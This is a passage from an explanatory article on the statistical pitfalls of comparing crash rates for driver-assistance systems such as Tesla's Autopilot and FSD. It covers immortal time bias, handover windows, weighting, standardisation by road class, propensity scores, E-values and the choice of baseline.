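The same error is easy to make with trips. Suppose there are a million freeway trips of 20 miles each, with 1 crash per million miles and a system that has no effect on crash risk. On half of the trips, drivers plan to turn the system on after 10 miles. An analyst labels a trip as automated if the system came on at any point, and counts all of that trip's miles as automated.

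The drivers who plan to use the system have about 5 crashes in the first 10 miles and 5 in the next 10. But those who crash in the first 10 miles never turn it on, so the analyst labels their trips manual. Automated trips end up with 5 crashes in 10 million miles, and manual trips with 15 in about 10 million. The ratio of crash rates is 0.33, so a system that has no effect appears to prevent two thirds of crashes. If the analyst instead starts counting at mile 10 in both groups, each has 5 crashes in 5 million miles and the ratio is 1.

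In a monthly analysis, a crash can also affect who counts as a regular user if the analyst requires at least 500 automated miles that month. Someone who crashes on the third and has no car for the rest of the month can't reach 500 miles. Classifying drivers by their use in the previous month would avoid this, but the study would then be about established users.

Starting the count too late causes a different bias. An analyst might drop the first 30 seconds after each activation to study only steady automated driving. This would exclude crashes that are part of the effect of turning the system on, such as those that happen because the driver is looking at the controls or wrongly thinks the system has engaged.

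Comparing individual miles by whether the system was on at the time avoids immortal time bias, because no mile's label depends on what happens later. But the analyst has to decide how to handle crashes that happen just after the system turns off.

### Handover before a crash

A driver using automation sees a stopped truck late, grabs the wheel and hits the truck a second later. The system is off at impact, so a simple count would record a manual crash. The same can happen when the software disengages on its own. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas that had been using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. Its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact on average.

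Sometimes the driver doesn't know that a handover has taken place. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which drivers apparently cancelled Autopilot's steering by accident when they turned the wheel, while its cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. It is hard to say whether the system was on in these crashes, because cruise control without steering is no longer partial automation.

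To deal with handovers, analysts often count a crash as automated if the system was on shortly before it. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting the company's request for European approval of FSD, uses five seconds. Tesla says this allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take over, and also covers cases in which the system aborts. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, uses 30 seconds and also covers attempts to turn the system on that the car rejected.

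The two rules have different purposes. NHTSA wants to hear about any crash that might reveal a defect, so it makes sense to include some in which automation played no part. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how far their vehicles travel, so these reports alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. Tesla uses its window to calculate rates, so including too many crashes is as much an error as including too few.

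Koopman objects that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to unexpected danger, and expects a 30-second window to reveal more crashes that FSD may have contributed to. Simulator studies give this some support. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to manual* that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. But unhurried takeovers may be slower than emergency ones, and Merat and colleagues simulated more advanced automation that doesn't require constant supervision.

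An example shows how much the window can matter. A fleet drives 100 million miles with the system on and 100 million with it off, and has 200 crashes. The system was on at impact in 40 of them. It had turned off less than 5 seconds earlier in another 20, and between 5 and 30 seconds earlier in 20 more. In the remaining 120, it had not been on during the 30 seconds before impact.

| The crash counts as automated if the system was on | Automated crashes | Manual crashes | Rate ratio, moving crashes only | Rate ratio, moving crashes and miles |
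|---|---|---|---|---|
| At impact | 40 | 160 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Within 5 seconds | 60 | 140 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Within 30 seconds | 80 | 120 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

If the analyst counts crashes in the 30 seconds after a handover as automated, the miles driven in those seconds should count as automated too. The last column makes this correction. Drivers here end automation once every 10 miles, for a total of 10 million handovers. At 60 mph, a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so 5 million miles move from the manual group to the automated one. The correction is small with a five-second window but matters more as the window widens.

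None of these ratios is necessarily right. Away from handovers, manual driving in the example has 1.26 crashes per million miles. At that rate, the driving between 5 and 30 seconds after a handover would produce about 5 crashes, but there were 20. The extra 15 may have happened because drivers were slow to regain control, or because people take over at exits and in roadworks, where they would have crashed more often anyway. A longer window after the handover therefore includes more of the crashes that automation caused, but also more that it didn't.

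The target trial handles this better because it counts crashes by the strategy assigned at time zero, regardless of who was steering at impact. In Hernán and Robins' hormone trial, a woman who stops treatment because of a blood clot is still following her assigned strategy, since the protocol requires stopping in that case. Likewise, a driver who takes over to avoid a truck is doing what the "on" strategy requires, and a crash two or twenty seconds later counts toward the "on" group. The "off" group also drives through exits and roadworks, so its crashes reflect the ordinary danger of those places too. The analyst still has to choose how long to follow each stretch, but uses the same follow-up time for both groups.

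Tesla's figures give a rough sense of how much its five-second rule could matter. On North American highways from January to October 2025, Tesla counted 142 crashes that deployed airbags or similar restraints in 1.21 billion miles with FSD. It counted 2,430 in 11.4 billion miles driven manually in its cars with active safety features. The crash rate with FSD was therefore 0.55 times the manual rate. For the two rates to be equal, about 104 of the manual crashes would need to have happened between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD was last on and be counted as FSD crashes instead, which would increase the FSD count by 73%.

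That seems like a lot. Of the 55 accidental-override crashes, at most 12 came five seconds or more after the override, or 28% of the number that came sooner. Increasing Tesla's FSD count by 28% would raise the ratio to 0.72. NHTSA's wider review also found that the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact in 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response. But these were older Autopilot crashes, and NHTSA chose them because someone had already linked them to Autopilot, so early handovers may be missing. The five-second rule probably doesn't explain the whole highway gap, but it could explain a substantial part. Tesla could settle this by publishing the ratio for several windows, moving the corresponding miles along with the crashes.

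### Grace periods and switching

Drivers joining a freeway usually merge and settle into a lane before turning the system on. A realistic trial of whole freeway trips would therefore give drivers in the "on" group a grace period to turn it on, such as two minutes from joining the freeway. This makes many more trips usable in the emulation, but if a driver crashes after one minute with the system still off, nobody knows whether they would have turned it on in time. Counting all such crashes as manual would bring back immortal time, because crashes while merging could never count in the "on" group.

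Hernán, Sauer and colleagues recommend either assigning such cases at random or making two copies (clones) of each and placing one in each group. In the driving example, a crash after one minute counts in both groups. If the driver turns the system on after 90 seconds, the analyst censors the "off" copy, meaning they stop following it at that point. If two minutes pass without the driver turning it on, the analyst censors the "on" copy. Because the two groups start out identical, cloning can be used to estimate a per-protocol effect but not an intention-to-treat effect.

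Censoring is also how analysts deal with drivers who switch partway through. But switching is rarely random, so the driving that remains can be unrepresentative. Drivers who keep automation on for 15 minutes will tend to be the ones whose roads stayed easy. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to stretches that resemble the censored ones. For a driving study, the steps are:

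1. Divide the follow-up into short intervals, such as one minute.
2. Censor each stretch when the driver departs from the assigned strategy.
3. Use the conditions recorded so far to estimate, for each interval, the probability that the driver keeps to the strategy.
4. Multiply these probabilities together up to the current interval, and weight the stretch by 1 divided by the result. A driver with a 50% chance of continuing through the first interval and an 80% chance through the second has a combined probability of 0.4 and a weight of 2.5.
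5. Calculate the weighted crash rates and their ratio. To estimate uncertainty, resample whole drivers, since each contributes many stretches.

Suppose a million stretches start with the system on and a million with it off. After five minutes, half of each group meets heavy traffic, and some drivers turn the system on or off. Over the next ten minutes, the crash risk is 10 per million stretches in light traffic and 50 per million in heavy traffic. The system again has no effect on the risk.

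| Strategy and traffic | Share who continue | Stretches that continue | Crashes | Weight | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, light | 80% | 400,000 | 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| On, heavy | 20% | 100,000 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Off, light | 40% | 200,000 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Off, heavy | 80% | 400,000 | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |

Without weights, the "on" group has 9 crashes in 500,000 stretches, or 18 per million, and the "off" group has 22 in 600,000, or about 37 per million. The ratio is 0.49. With weights, each group represents a million stretches again and has 30 crashes, so the ratio is 1.

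Adjusting for traffic and other conditions after time zero in an ordinary regression can remove part of the effect under study or introduce new bias, because those conditions can be partly a result of using the system. Automation may change how fast people drive, which lane they stay in and how tired they get, and each of these can affect both whether they switch and whether they crash. Weighting avoids this problem, as long as the analyst has recorded the conditions that influence both switching and crashes. But weighted estimates become unstable when very few drivers keep the system on. If only 1% of drivers kept it on in snow, each of their stretches would get a weight of 100, and a single crash could dominate the result.

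The analyst must not censor a stretch the moment a driver takes over in response to a hazard, because that would drop the crashes that follow late takeovers, which are some of the most important ones. Logs seldom record why a driver took over, so the censoring rule can't depend on the reason. In the table, a driver has a minute to turn the system back on once it is available. The analyst censors the stretch only when that minute runs out, and counts any crash before then in the "on" group.

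### Conditions nobody recorded

A well-designed emulation can still give the wrong answer. Hernán and colleagues wrote in their 2025 article on the framework that it solves problems caused by incorrect design but not those caused by limitations of the data. Hubbard, Gatsonis and colleagues (2024), in *"Target Trial Emulation" for Observational Studies*, stress the dangers more and conclude that the method "is not a panacea". The two groups differ mainly in emphasis, since both accept that unmeasured confounders can bias an emulation.

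Hubbard and colleagues illustrate this with a study of two Covid-19 vaccines in US veterans. The researchers aligned eligibility, assignment and follow-up at the first dose, and matched people on characteristics such as age, sex, race and whether they lived in a city. The result could still have been biased if people in riskier occupations had been more likely to get one vaccine than the other. Comparisons of a treatment with no treatment, such as automation with manual driving, are usually more vulnerable to this kind of bias than comparisons of two similar treatments, such as these vaccines.

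Driving data can omit even basic conditions. Tesla separates crashes by road type in its dossier, but acknowledges that its whole-fleet comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather or time of day. A company could add these from maps and weather records. It would be much harder to record whether the driver ahead was weaving, or whether the person at the wheel had just had an argument. The Super Cruise data showed that drivers distinguish between situations that analysts would put in the same category.

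Hernán and Robins suggest also emulating the reverse trial, which might reveal such hidden confounding. This trial compares stopping with continuing among people already using a treatment. If both starting and stopping seem to reduce harm, at least one of the emulations has probably failed. For driver assistance, however, this check could easily miss the main problem, because drivers tend to turn automation on as the road gets easier and off as it gets harder. Even if the system did nothing, starting it would appear to prevent crashes and stopping it would appear to cause them, so the two results would agree although both were wrong.

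## Adjusting for the conditions of use

An analyst can use records of road type, weather, traffic and time of day to compare driving with the system on and off in similar conditions. How much this corrects for selective use depends on which conditions the records cover and how finely they divide them, and some of what drivers respond to will never appear in a log.

### Stratification and standardisation

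Stratification means splitting the driving into strata, which are groups with similar conditions, and comparing crash rates within each. For the invented fleet with the useless system, the crude rate ratio is 0.30, but the ratio is 1 within both the easy miles and the hard miles.

Real data need more strata than two, and most of them will hold too few crashes to interpret separately. Standardisation combines them by applying both sets of crash rates to the same mix of conditions. For the use effect, the right mix is the one in which drivers had the system on:

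1. In each stratum, divide manual crashes by manual miles to get the manual crash rate.
2. Multiply that rate by the miles driven with the system on in the same stratum. This gives the crashes one would expect if people had driven those miles manually.
3. Add up the expected crashes over all strata.
4. Divide the actual number of crashes with the system on by this total.

If *m*ᵢ is the mileage with the system on in stratum *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the manual crash rate there, then

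standardised rate ratio = crashes with the system on / Σ *m*ᵢ*r*ᵢ.

At 1 crash per million easy miles and 5 per million hard ones, the expected number of crashes for the invented fleet is 45 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 70. The fleet actually had 70 crashes, so the ratio of actual to expected crashes is 1.

The method assumes that, within a stratum, the miles driven with the system would have been as dangerous as the manual miles if the system had not been used. This is less believable the more relevant conditions the strata leave out. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that dividing crashes by miles isn't enough to make a comparison valid. It cites RAVE, a checklist for studies of automated driving that includes accounting for geography, road type, operating conditions and the limits within which the system is designed to work. Public crash rates for partial automation seldom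 account for more than road type.

### When only totals are public

Tesla's quarterly reports for 2018 to 2021 gave the average distance between crashes for driving with Autopilot and for driving with active safety features alone, but no crash counts, mileages or road types. To adjust for road type, Goodall used the MIT fleet's freeway shares (93% and 30%) and the older naturalistic study's figure of 2.01 for the relative risk off the freeway.

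Tesla's figures for the first quarter of 2021 imply 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without. If 7% of Autopilot miles are off freeways and are 2.01 times as risky as freeway miles, the average Autopilot rate is 0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07 times the freeway rate, so the freeway rate is 22.3. Goodall then applied the national mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads, which gives 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. The same steps give a manual rate of about 49. The adjustment raises that quarter's ratio of Autopilot to manual crash rates from 0.49 to 0.78.

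Adjustment reduced Autopilot's average advantage over all 11 quarters from 43% to 10%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which road mix alone produced a ratio of 0.63, since dividing the unadjusted ratio of 0.57 by 0.63 gives about 0.9. The adjusted results varied a lot by quarter. The ratio was as low as 0.68 in early 2020, but Autopilot had the higher crash rate in two quarters of 2019.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 2.01. Goodall counted crashes that were severe or bad enough to report to the police, but the naturalistic study also gives rates for other definitions. Repeating the calculation with each of them gives very different answers:

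| Crashes counted in the naturalistic study | Risk off the freeway relative to on it | Autopilot's adjusted crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 0.90 | 47% lower |
| Severe | 1.83 | 15% lower |
| Severe or police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 2.01 | 10% lower |
| All, including minor | 3.38 | 30% higher |

The study recorded only about nine airbag crashes, too few to compare road types, so the first row is weak evidence even though it seems closest to Tesla's measure, which counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. Tesla's figures for 2025 are much better evidence. In them, the risk of a restraint-deploying collision in manual driving is about 3.5 times higher off the highway. With that number, Goodall's calculation would give Autopilot a crash rate a third higher than that of manual driving. The two sources define roads differently and are years apart,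 so this result isn't an estimate of Autopilot's effect, but it shows that the 10% could easily have the wrong sign.

Goodall also adjusted for age. Nearly half of Tesla owners in a 2018 survey were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of licensed US drivers, and reweighting to the national age mix raised the crash rates by about 11%. This changes how Teslas compare with the average American car, but not how Autopilot compares with manual driving, because Goodall had one age distribution for all Tesla owners and applied it to both.

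Lennox and colleagues applied the same method to later Tesla data and still found a benefit. They converted the manual crash rate to a highway-only rate and compared it with Autopilot's published rate. In their regression, Autopilot was 8.38 below an intercept of 40.39, about a fifth lower (*p* = 0.027). The gap widened over time (*p* = 0.010) because Autopilot's crash rate fell while the manual rate stayed flat. Either better software or a change in when people used Autopilot could explain that, and adjusting for road type doesn't separate the two. A larger off-highway risk would shrink this benefit, as it would Goodall's. All four authors worked at Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Their inputs are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

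### Tesla's 2025 collisions by road class

Tesla has since published the data that Goodall lacked. The dossier for its European application lists miles and collisions on four classes of road in North America from January to October 2025. "Major" collisions are those in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. The manual miles were driven in Teslas with active safety features. The last column multiplies the manual collision rate by the FSD mileage.

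| Road class | FSD miles (millions) | FSD collisions | Manual miles (millions) | Manual collisions | Rate ratio | Expected collisions on FSD miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 11,409 | 2,430 | 0.55 | 257 |
| Arterial | 201 | 29 | 2,511 | 1,153 | 0.31 | 92 |
| Urban collector | 423 | 162 | 8,258 | 6,275 | 0.50 | 321 |
| Local access | 82 | 49 | 2,812 | 2,810 | 0.60 | 82 |
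| All | 1,912 | 382 | 24,990 | 12,668 | 0.39 | 753 |

The expected collisions add up to 753 before rounding. The crude rate ratio from the totals is 0.200 collisions per million miles divided by 0.507, or 0.39. The standardised ratio is 382 divided by 753, or 0.51. Road class therefore accounts for part of the gap, but FSD still has about half the collisions expected at manual rates. For minor collisions, which were hard enough to register but didn't deploy a restraint, the same adjustment raises the ratio from 0.39 to 0.47.

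Road class matters less here than it did for early Autopilot because people now use the system in town. About 37% of FSD miles were off the highway, compared with 54% of manual miles. A rough 95% confidence interval for the standardised ratio is 0.46 to 0.56, so chance can't explain the remaining gap either.

The dossier also has the data to adjust for season. Manual drivers had 0.24 major collisions per million highway miles from January to March, 0.19 from July to September and 0.27 in October. Splitting each road class by quarter gives 16 strata, and the expected number of collisions is again 753. Season clearly affects risk, but it didn't bias the total because of how FSD and manual miles were spread over the year.

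Adjustment can also work in a system's favour. Highways made up 73% of FSD miles in early 2024 but only 62% in October 2025, a shift that Tesla attributes to a major software release. At 2025 manual collision rates, that shift alone would raise FSD's collisions per mile by 19% with no change in how safely it drives. Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, notes in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the off-highway share in Tesla's safety reports has continued to rise, from 36% to 42% in about a year. Motorhead reads the recent increase in collisions per mile as a decline in safety, but some of it is probably due to the new mix of roads.

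Standardising by road class moves the estimate from 0.39 to 0.51 and, by the same rough approximation, widens the margin of error by less than 2%. Tesla says on its safety report page that it limits its processing of the data because adjustments can "introduce inadvertent noise and bias", but here, leaving the data unadjusted adds far more bias than the noise it avoids.

### What road class leaves out

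Tesla discloses several factors it didn't control for in this comparison, including traffic, weather, time of day and "scenario complexity" (such as unprotected turns, merging in heavy traffic and construction zones).

The company accepts that these could affect when drivers choose FSD, and describes its results as "observational associations under stratified exposure conditions" rather than causal estimates. It also argues that road class is a meaningful proxy for complexity, because roads of the same class tend to have similar traffic, speeds and intersections.

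Its European figures suggest that road class is a weak proxy for driving conditions. Europeans driving Teslas manually, with active safety features, had 38% to 45% fewer major collisions per mile than North Americans doing the same on the same class of road. Neither group was using FSD, so something else must account for the difference, perhaps road design, traffic, speed or the drivers. On highways, this gap is as large as the one credited to FSD. North Americans using FSD had 0.118 major collisions per million highway miles, and Europeans driving manually had 0.117. Conditions surely differ more between the two continents than between FSD and manual driving within one, but they can clearly vary a lot within a road class.

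Tesla offers its tests on fixed routes in six European cities as a partial remedy, because it sorted the results by weather and time of day. It counted no safety-critical events in over 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and roundabouts. But trained staff supervised the cars, and the results include no manual driving on the same routes. The tests also covered only about 14,000 miles, judging by the listed route lengths and number of runs. European Tesla drivers have about 0.45 major collisions per million miles on urban collector roads, so one would expect about 0.006 in that distance. Even if these routes were ten times as dangerous, a record of no collisions would provide almost no evidence about whether FSD prevents them.

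### Propensity scores and weighting

If a company recorded the missing conditions and stratified by them, it would soon have too few collisions for the number of strata. Four road classes, four levels of traffic, three kinds of weather, and day or night make 96 strata, and adding speed limit and region could make thousands. Many would contain no collisions, or no miles with the system on.

A propensity score replaces all these conditions with one number, *e*, the probability that the system is on given the recorded conditions. The analyst usually estimates it by logistic regression, using every stretch of eligible driving, and then weights each stretch so that the two groups have the same mix of conditions. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, show that different weights correspond to different target populations, and so answer different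 questions. The last column applies each set of weights to Tesla's four road classes:

| Target | Weight, system on | Weight, system off | Rate ratio for FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles where people used the system | 1 | *e* / (1 − *e*) | 0.508 |
| Miles where they didn't | (1 − *e*) / *e* | 1 | 0.517 |
| All miles | 1 / *e* | 1 / (1 − *e*) | 0.516 |
| Miles where either was likely (overlap weights) | 1 − *e* | *e* | 0.508 |

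The first row is for the use effect and gives the same result as standardisation. For example, FSD covered 9.6% of the highway miles in the table, so each manual highway mile gets a weight of 0.096 / 0.904, or 0.106. Multiplying the 2,430 manual highway collisions by 0.106 gives 257, the same expected number as before. The two methods differ only when the analyst uses a regression to smooth over strata with little data.

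The third row uses inverse-probability weights to estimate the effect of universal use. It requires the strongest assumption, that FSD would perform as well on miles where drivers now leave it off as on miles of the same road class where they use it. The close agreement between the rows doesn't support that assumption, because they all rely on road class alone.

Overlap weights, in the last row, give the most influence to conditions in which people might well have either used the system or not. In the Tesla data, FSD is rare on every class of road, so 1 − *e* is close to 1 and the weights nearly match those in the first row. Li and colleagues point out that this holds for rare treatments in general. With strata like these, overlap weighting also gives exactly the same rate ratio as the Mantel–Haenszel method, an old way of pooling strata. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar link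 for strata based on the propensity score in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use*.

Inverse-probability weighting can give a few people far too much weight when *e* is close to 0 or 1. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of US medical spending, comparing white and Asian respondents with similar health and demographics. One Asian woman had a body mass index of 55.4, very unusual in her group, and the method gave her almost a third of the total weight of 1,522 people. The weighted groups then differed more on several characteristics than the unweighted ones. With overlap weights, no one's share exceeded 0.08%. The estimated spending gap was $2,458 with inverse-probability weights and $1,302 with overlap weights.

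Analysts often deal with extreme weights by dropping cases whose scores fall beyond a cutoff, but the estimate can depend on the cutoff. In a comparison of white and Hispanic respondents from the same survey, the estimate ranged from $446 to $1,247 depending on which cases the researchers dropped. Overlap weights need no cutoff because they gradually reduce the weight of extreme cases. However, the resulting target population depends on the data and may be hard to describe, so Lu and colleagues recommend publishing a table of its characteristics. For driving, the table would give the share of weighted miles in rain, at night and in heavy traffic.

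Overlap weights can also make estimates more precise. Li and colleagues reanalysed data on 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted to measure heart function. Doctors had used the catheter more on sicker patients. Survival at 30 days was 7.4 percentage points lower with the catheter before any weighting, 5.9 points lower with inverse-probability weights and 6.5 points lower with overlap weights. The standard error was 2.5 points with inverse-probability weights and 1.3 points with overlap weights.

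For a driving study, the analyst should settle the propensity model before looking at collisions, so that the results can't influence it. Li and colleagues suggest sorting cases into tenths by propensity score and checking that the predicted share of use matches the actual share in each tenth. They also favour a detailed model over a simple one, because people's decisions may depend on combinations of conditions. A driver might use FSD in daytime rain and on dry nights, but not on rainy nights. With a logistic model, overlap weights make the average of every included condition exactly equal between driving with FSD and driving without it. This can be falsely reassuring, because unrecorded conditions may still be as unbalanced as before.

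### Conditions without overlap

All these methods need overlap, which means that every condition in the comparison must include both use and non-use. Road classes easily meet this requirement, with at least 82 million FSD miles in each, but finer strata may not. If the software always hands over control in dense fog, there are no FSD miles in dense fog, and no weighting can estimate how the system would have done there. The analyst has to leave dense fog out and say that the result doesn't cover it. Where drivers could use the system but hardly ever do, as in the earlier example of snow, an estimate is possible but unstable.

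A regression will produce an estimate in both cases, by assuming that patterns from other conditions continue into the gap. Goodall's adjustment similarly assumed that Autopilot's crash rate, like that of human drivers, was 2.01 times as high off the freeway as on it. Only 7% of Autopilot miles were off the freeway, and Tesla published no separate crash rate for them. Lu and colleagues suggest comparing the estimate for everyone with the one from overlap weights. A large difference means that overlap is poor or that the effect varies with conditions, and either way a single average would mislead.

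Narrowing the strata reduces the confounding within them but also reduces the overlap between miles driven with the system on and off. Similarly, as a propensity model gets better at predicting when drivers turn the system on, its scores move towards 0 and 1 and fewer comparable miles remain. If recorded conditions fully determined drivers' choices, there would be no comparable miles. Adjustment therefore depends on drivers sometimes making different choices in the same conditions for reasons unrelated to risk, such as habit or mood.

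### Different cars and different drivers

Besides road, traffic and weather, the two groups in Tesla's table differ in their drivers and cars. The FSD miles come only from cars with Hardware 4, a recent generation of Tesla's onboard computer. The dossier states no such limit for the manual miles, so they probably include miles driven in older Teslas and by owners who never paid for FSD. If so, part of the 0.51 reflects differences between newer and older cars, or between FSD subscribers and everyone else.

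Such differences can be large. In Tesla's figures, its oldest cars, which lack active safety features, had two to three times as many major collisions per mile under manual control as its other manually driven cars on the same class of road. The missing safety features must explain some of this gap, but the cars' age and differences in who owns them may also contribute. The gap between manual driving in newer and older Hardware 4-era cars is likely much smaller, though nobody outside the company can check.

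Differences between drivers can make a system look beneficial when it isn't, even if each driver uses it at random. Suppose that careful drivers have 0.3 collisions per million miles and use a system that has no effect on collisions for half of their driving, while other drivers have 0.6 and use it for a tenth. If both groups drive equally far, the rate ratio is 0.71. Making each driver a separate stratum removes this bias because it compares drivers only with themselves. Drivers who always or never use the system don't affect the result. The comparison also requires knowing who was driving. Otherwise, a parent who uses FSD and a teenager who drives the same car manually would look like one person who crashes more without it.

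### The miles that users take back

Comparing drivers with themselves doesn't correct for their choice of when to take over from the system. When a driver sees a confusing work zone ahead and takes over, the miles through it count as manual driving. A collision there also counts as manual, unless it happens within five seconds of the takeover, in which case Tesla attributes it to FSD. This removes some of the most dangerous miles from the system's record on every class of road.

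A system that has no effect on collisions can appear to prevent many of them if users take over for a small share of dangerous miles. Suppose users drive manually for 5% of the miles on which they had meant to use the system, and these are ten times as dangerous as the rest. The remaining miles then have a collision rate of 1 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 10), or 0.69 times the average for all the intended miles. If ordinary manual driving has that same average, the system appears to prevent 31% of collisions.

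The 5% of miles taken back would have to be about 20 times as dangerous as the rest to produce a ratio of 0.51 this way. If drivers took back 10%, those miles would have to be about 11 times as dangerous. Those are large differences, but risk varies much more from moment to moment than average risk does between road classes. Merging across a work zone in heavy traffic could plausibly be 20 times as dangerous as cruising in an empty lane. The dossier doesn't report the collision rate on miles that drivers took back, so it's hard to say how much this effect contributes to the ratio.

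### How much hidden selection would erase the difference

One can still ask how strong hidden selection would have to be to explain the whole result. The simplest version imagines a single unrecorded condition that is either present or absent. Let it multiply collision risk by *k*, and let it cover a share *s* of FSD miles and *u* of manual miles, once both groups have the same mix of roads. If FSD's effect is the same with and without this condition, then

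corrected ratio = observed ratio × (1 + (*k* − 1)*u*) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*).

This is the inverse of the formula for the useless system. If the condition triples the risk and makes up 30% of manual miles but 10% of FSD miles, the correction is 1.6 / 1.2, which raises the ratio from 0.51 to 0.68. If it instead multiplies the risk by five and makes up 35% of manual miles but 5% of FSD miles, the correction is 2.4 / 1.2, which raises the ratio to 1.02, and FSD would have no benefit.

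| Risk in the hidden condition | 20% of manual miles, 10% of FSD miles | 30% and 10% | 35% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 3 times | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 5 times | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| 10 times | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.45 |

The habits of Super Cruise drivers give some idea of which cells are realistic. If 10% of manual miles are in rain, the follow-up study's odds ratio of 1.67 for dry weather implies that about 6% of FSD miles are too. Even if rain doubles the risk, the ratio only moves to 0.53. Traffic could matter more. If 30% of manual miles are in heavier traffic and this triples the risk, the two studies' odds ratios for traffic put the corrected ratio between 0.61 and 0.73. Heavier traffic may not triple the risk of collisions that deploy airbags, though, because congested traffic is slow.

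Road class gives another benchmark. Adjusting for it multiplied the ratio by 1.29. Adjusting for two more independent conditions with the same influence would raise the ratio to 0.84, and a third would raise it to 1.08. To erase the difference, hidden selection would therefore have to be nearly three times as strong as selection by road class, on a multiplicative scale. That seems too large an effect for weather or lighting alone, but the hidden differences also include traffic, drivers, cars and the miles that users take over from the system. Four separate biases that each made manual driving look 20% more dangerous would be enough. Some benefit seems more likely than none, but these data can't establish it, and the true reduction is probably well below 49%.

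Epidemiologists often compress this kind of analysis into a single number called the E-value. For a rate ratio below 1, take its inverse, *R*, and compute

E = *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)).

For the estimate of 0.51, *R* is 1.97 and the E-value is about 3.35. A hidden condition could explain the whole result if it made driving 3.35 times as risky and was 3.35 times as common in manual driving as in FSD driving, but not if it was weaker in both respects. For 0.56, the end of the confidence interval closest to 1, the E-value is about 3.0.

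Critics of the E-value object that it only restates the rate ratio on another scale and doesn't measure how well a study dealt with confounding. In the Tesla data, for example, the crude ratio of 0.39, which ignores even road class, has an E-value of 4.5, so the worse analysis appears more robust. The invented fleet would get 6.0 even though its system did nothing. Its hard roads were only five times as risky as its easy ones, but they were nine times as common in manual driving as with the system on, which was enough to produce the apparent benefit. Readers who take an E-value of 6 to mean that a confounder must exceed 6 in both respects will be wrongly reassured.

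The E-value can also mislead in the other direction, because it uses the worst case for how common the condition is. To explain a ratio of 0.51 with two factors of 3.35, the condition would have to be present on every manual mile and on 30% of FSD miles. If it were present on 20% of manual miles and 6% of FSD miles, the corrected ratio would be only 0.65. People also tend to compare the E-value with one suspected confounder at a time, when several weaker ones may act together. The E-value doesn't account for collisions that were missed or assigned to the wrong group, either. A table like the one above takes more space, but readers can see the assumptions and replace them with better ones.

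### Recording how difficult each situation is

Better data would narrow these possibilities far more than any formula. A car with cameras and a driving computer already detects much of what makes a situation dangerous, including nearby vehicles, rain, glare, lane markings and pedestrians. Its software could use these data to score the difficulty of driving every few seconds, whether or not the automation is on. The company could then standardise by difficulty as well as by road class.

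Suppose a company does this for highways and finds the following:

| Difficulty | System-on miles (millions) | System-on collisions | Manual miles (millions) | Manual collisions | Expected collisions on system-on miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 64 | 3,000 | 300 | 80 |
| Medium | 150 | 48 | 1,500 | 600 | 60 |
| High | 50 | 48 | 500 | 600 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 200 |

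All the driving was on one class of road, and the crude collision ratio is 0.53. However, the system was on mostly during easy driving, and adjusting for driving conditions raises the ratio to 160 / 200, or 0.80. The system therefore prevents a fifth of collisions, and the rest of the apparent benefit comes from selective use.

The score has to mean the same thing in both groups, so it should come from the same sensors and the same software version. The company should fit it only to manual driving, so that the system's own effect doesn't affect the score. The score should describe the situation before the driver decides whether to use the system, and leave out anything the system itself changes, such as the distance to the car ahead.

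Outsiders would need a way to check the score. The simplest test is whether manual collision rates rise steeply from the lowest band to the highest. If they barely rise, the score doesn't measure difficulty well, and adjusting for the score will achieve little. A company could publish miles and collisions for ten bands without revealing where anyone drove. The same approach could work for a coding agent if a separate model rated every task before the user chose whether to delegate it.

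## Choosing what to compare with

Adjustment is easier when the two groups differ less to begin with. Analysts can often reduce the differences by choosing a comparator that people use in similar situations to the system. This choice can determine whether the same miles driven with a system look excellent or unremarkable.

### From 5.9 times to 1.8 times

In November 2025, Tesla reported that cars using FSD on North American highways travelled about 8.9 million miles per major collision. Teslas driven manually with active safety features travelled 5 million, and Tesla put the US average at 1.5 million. Koopman argues that the manually driven Teslas are the relevant baseline for asking whether FSD is safer on than off. Cars using FSD travelled about 1.8 times as far per major collision as those Teslas, compared with 5.9 times as far as the US average.

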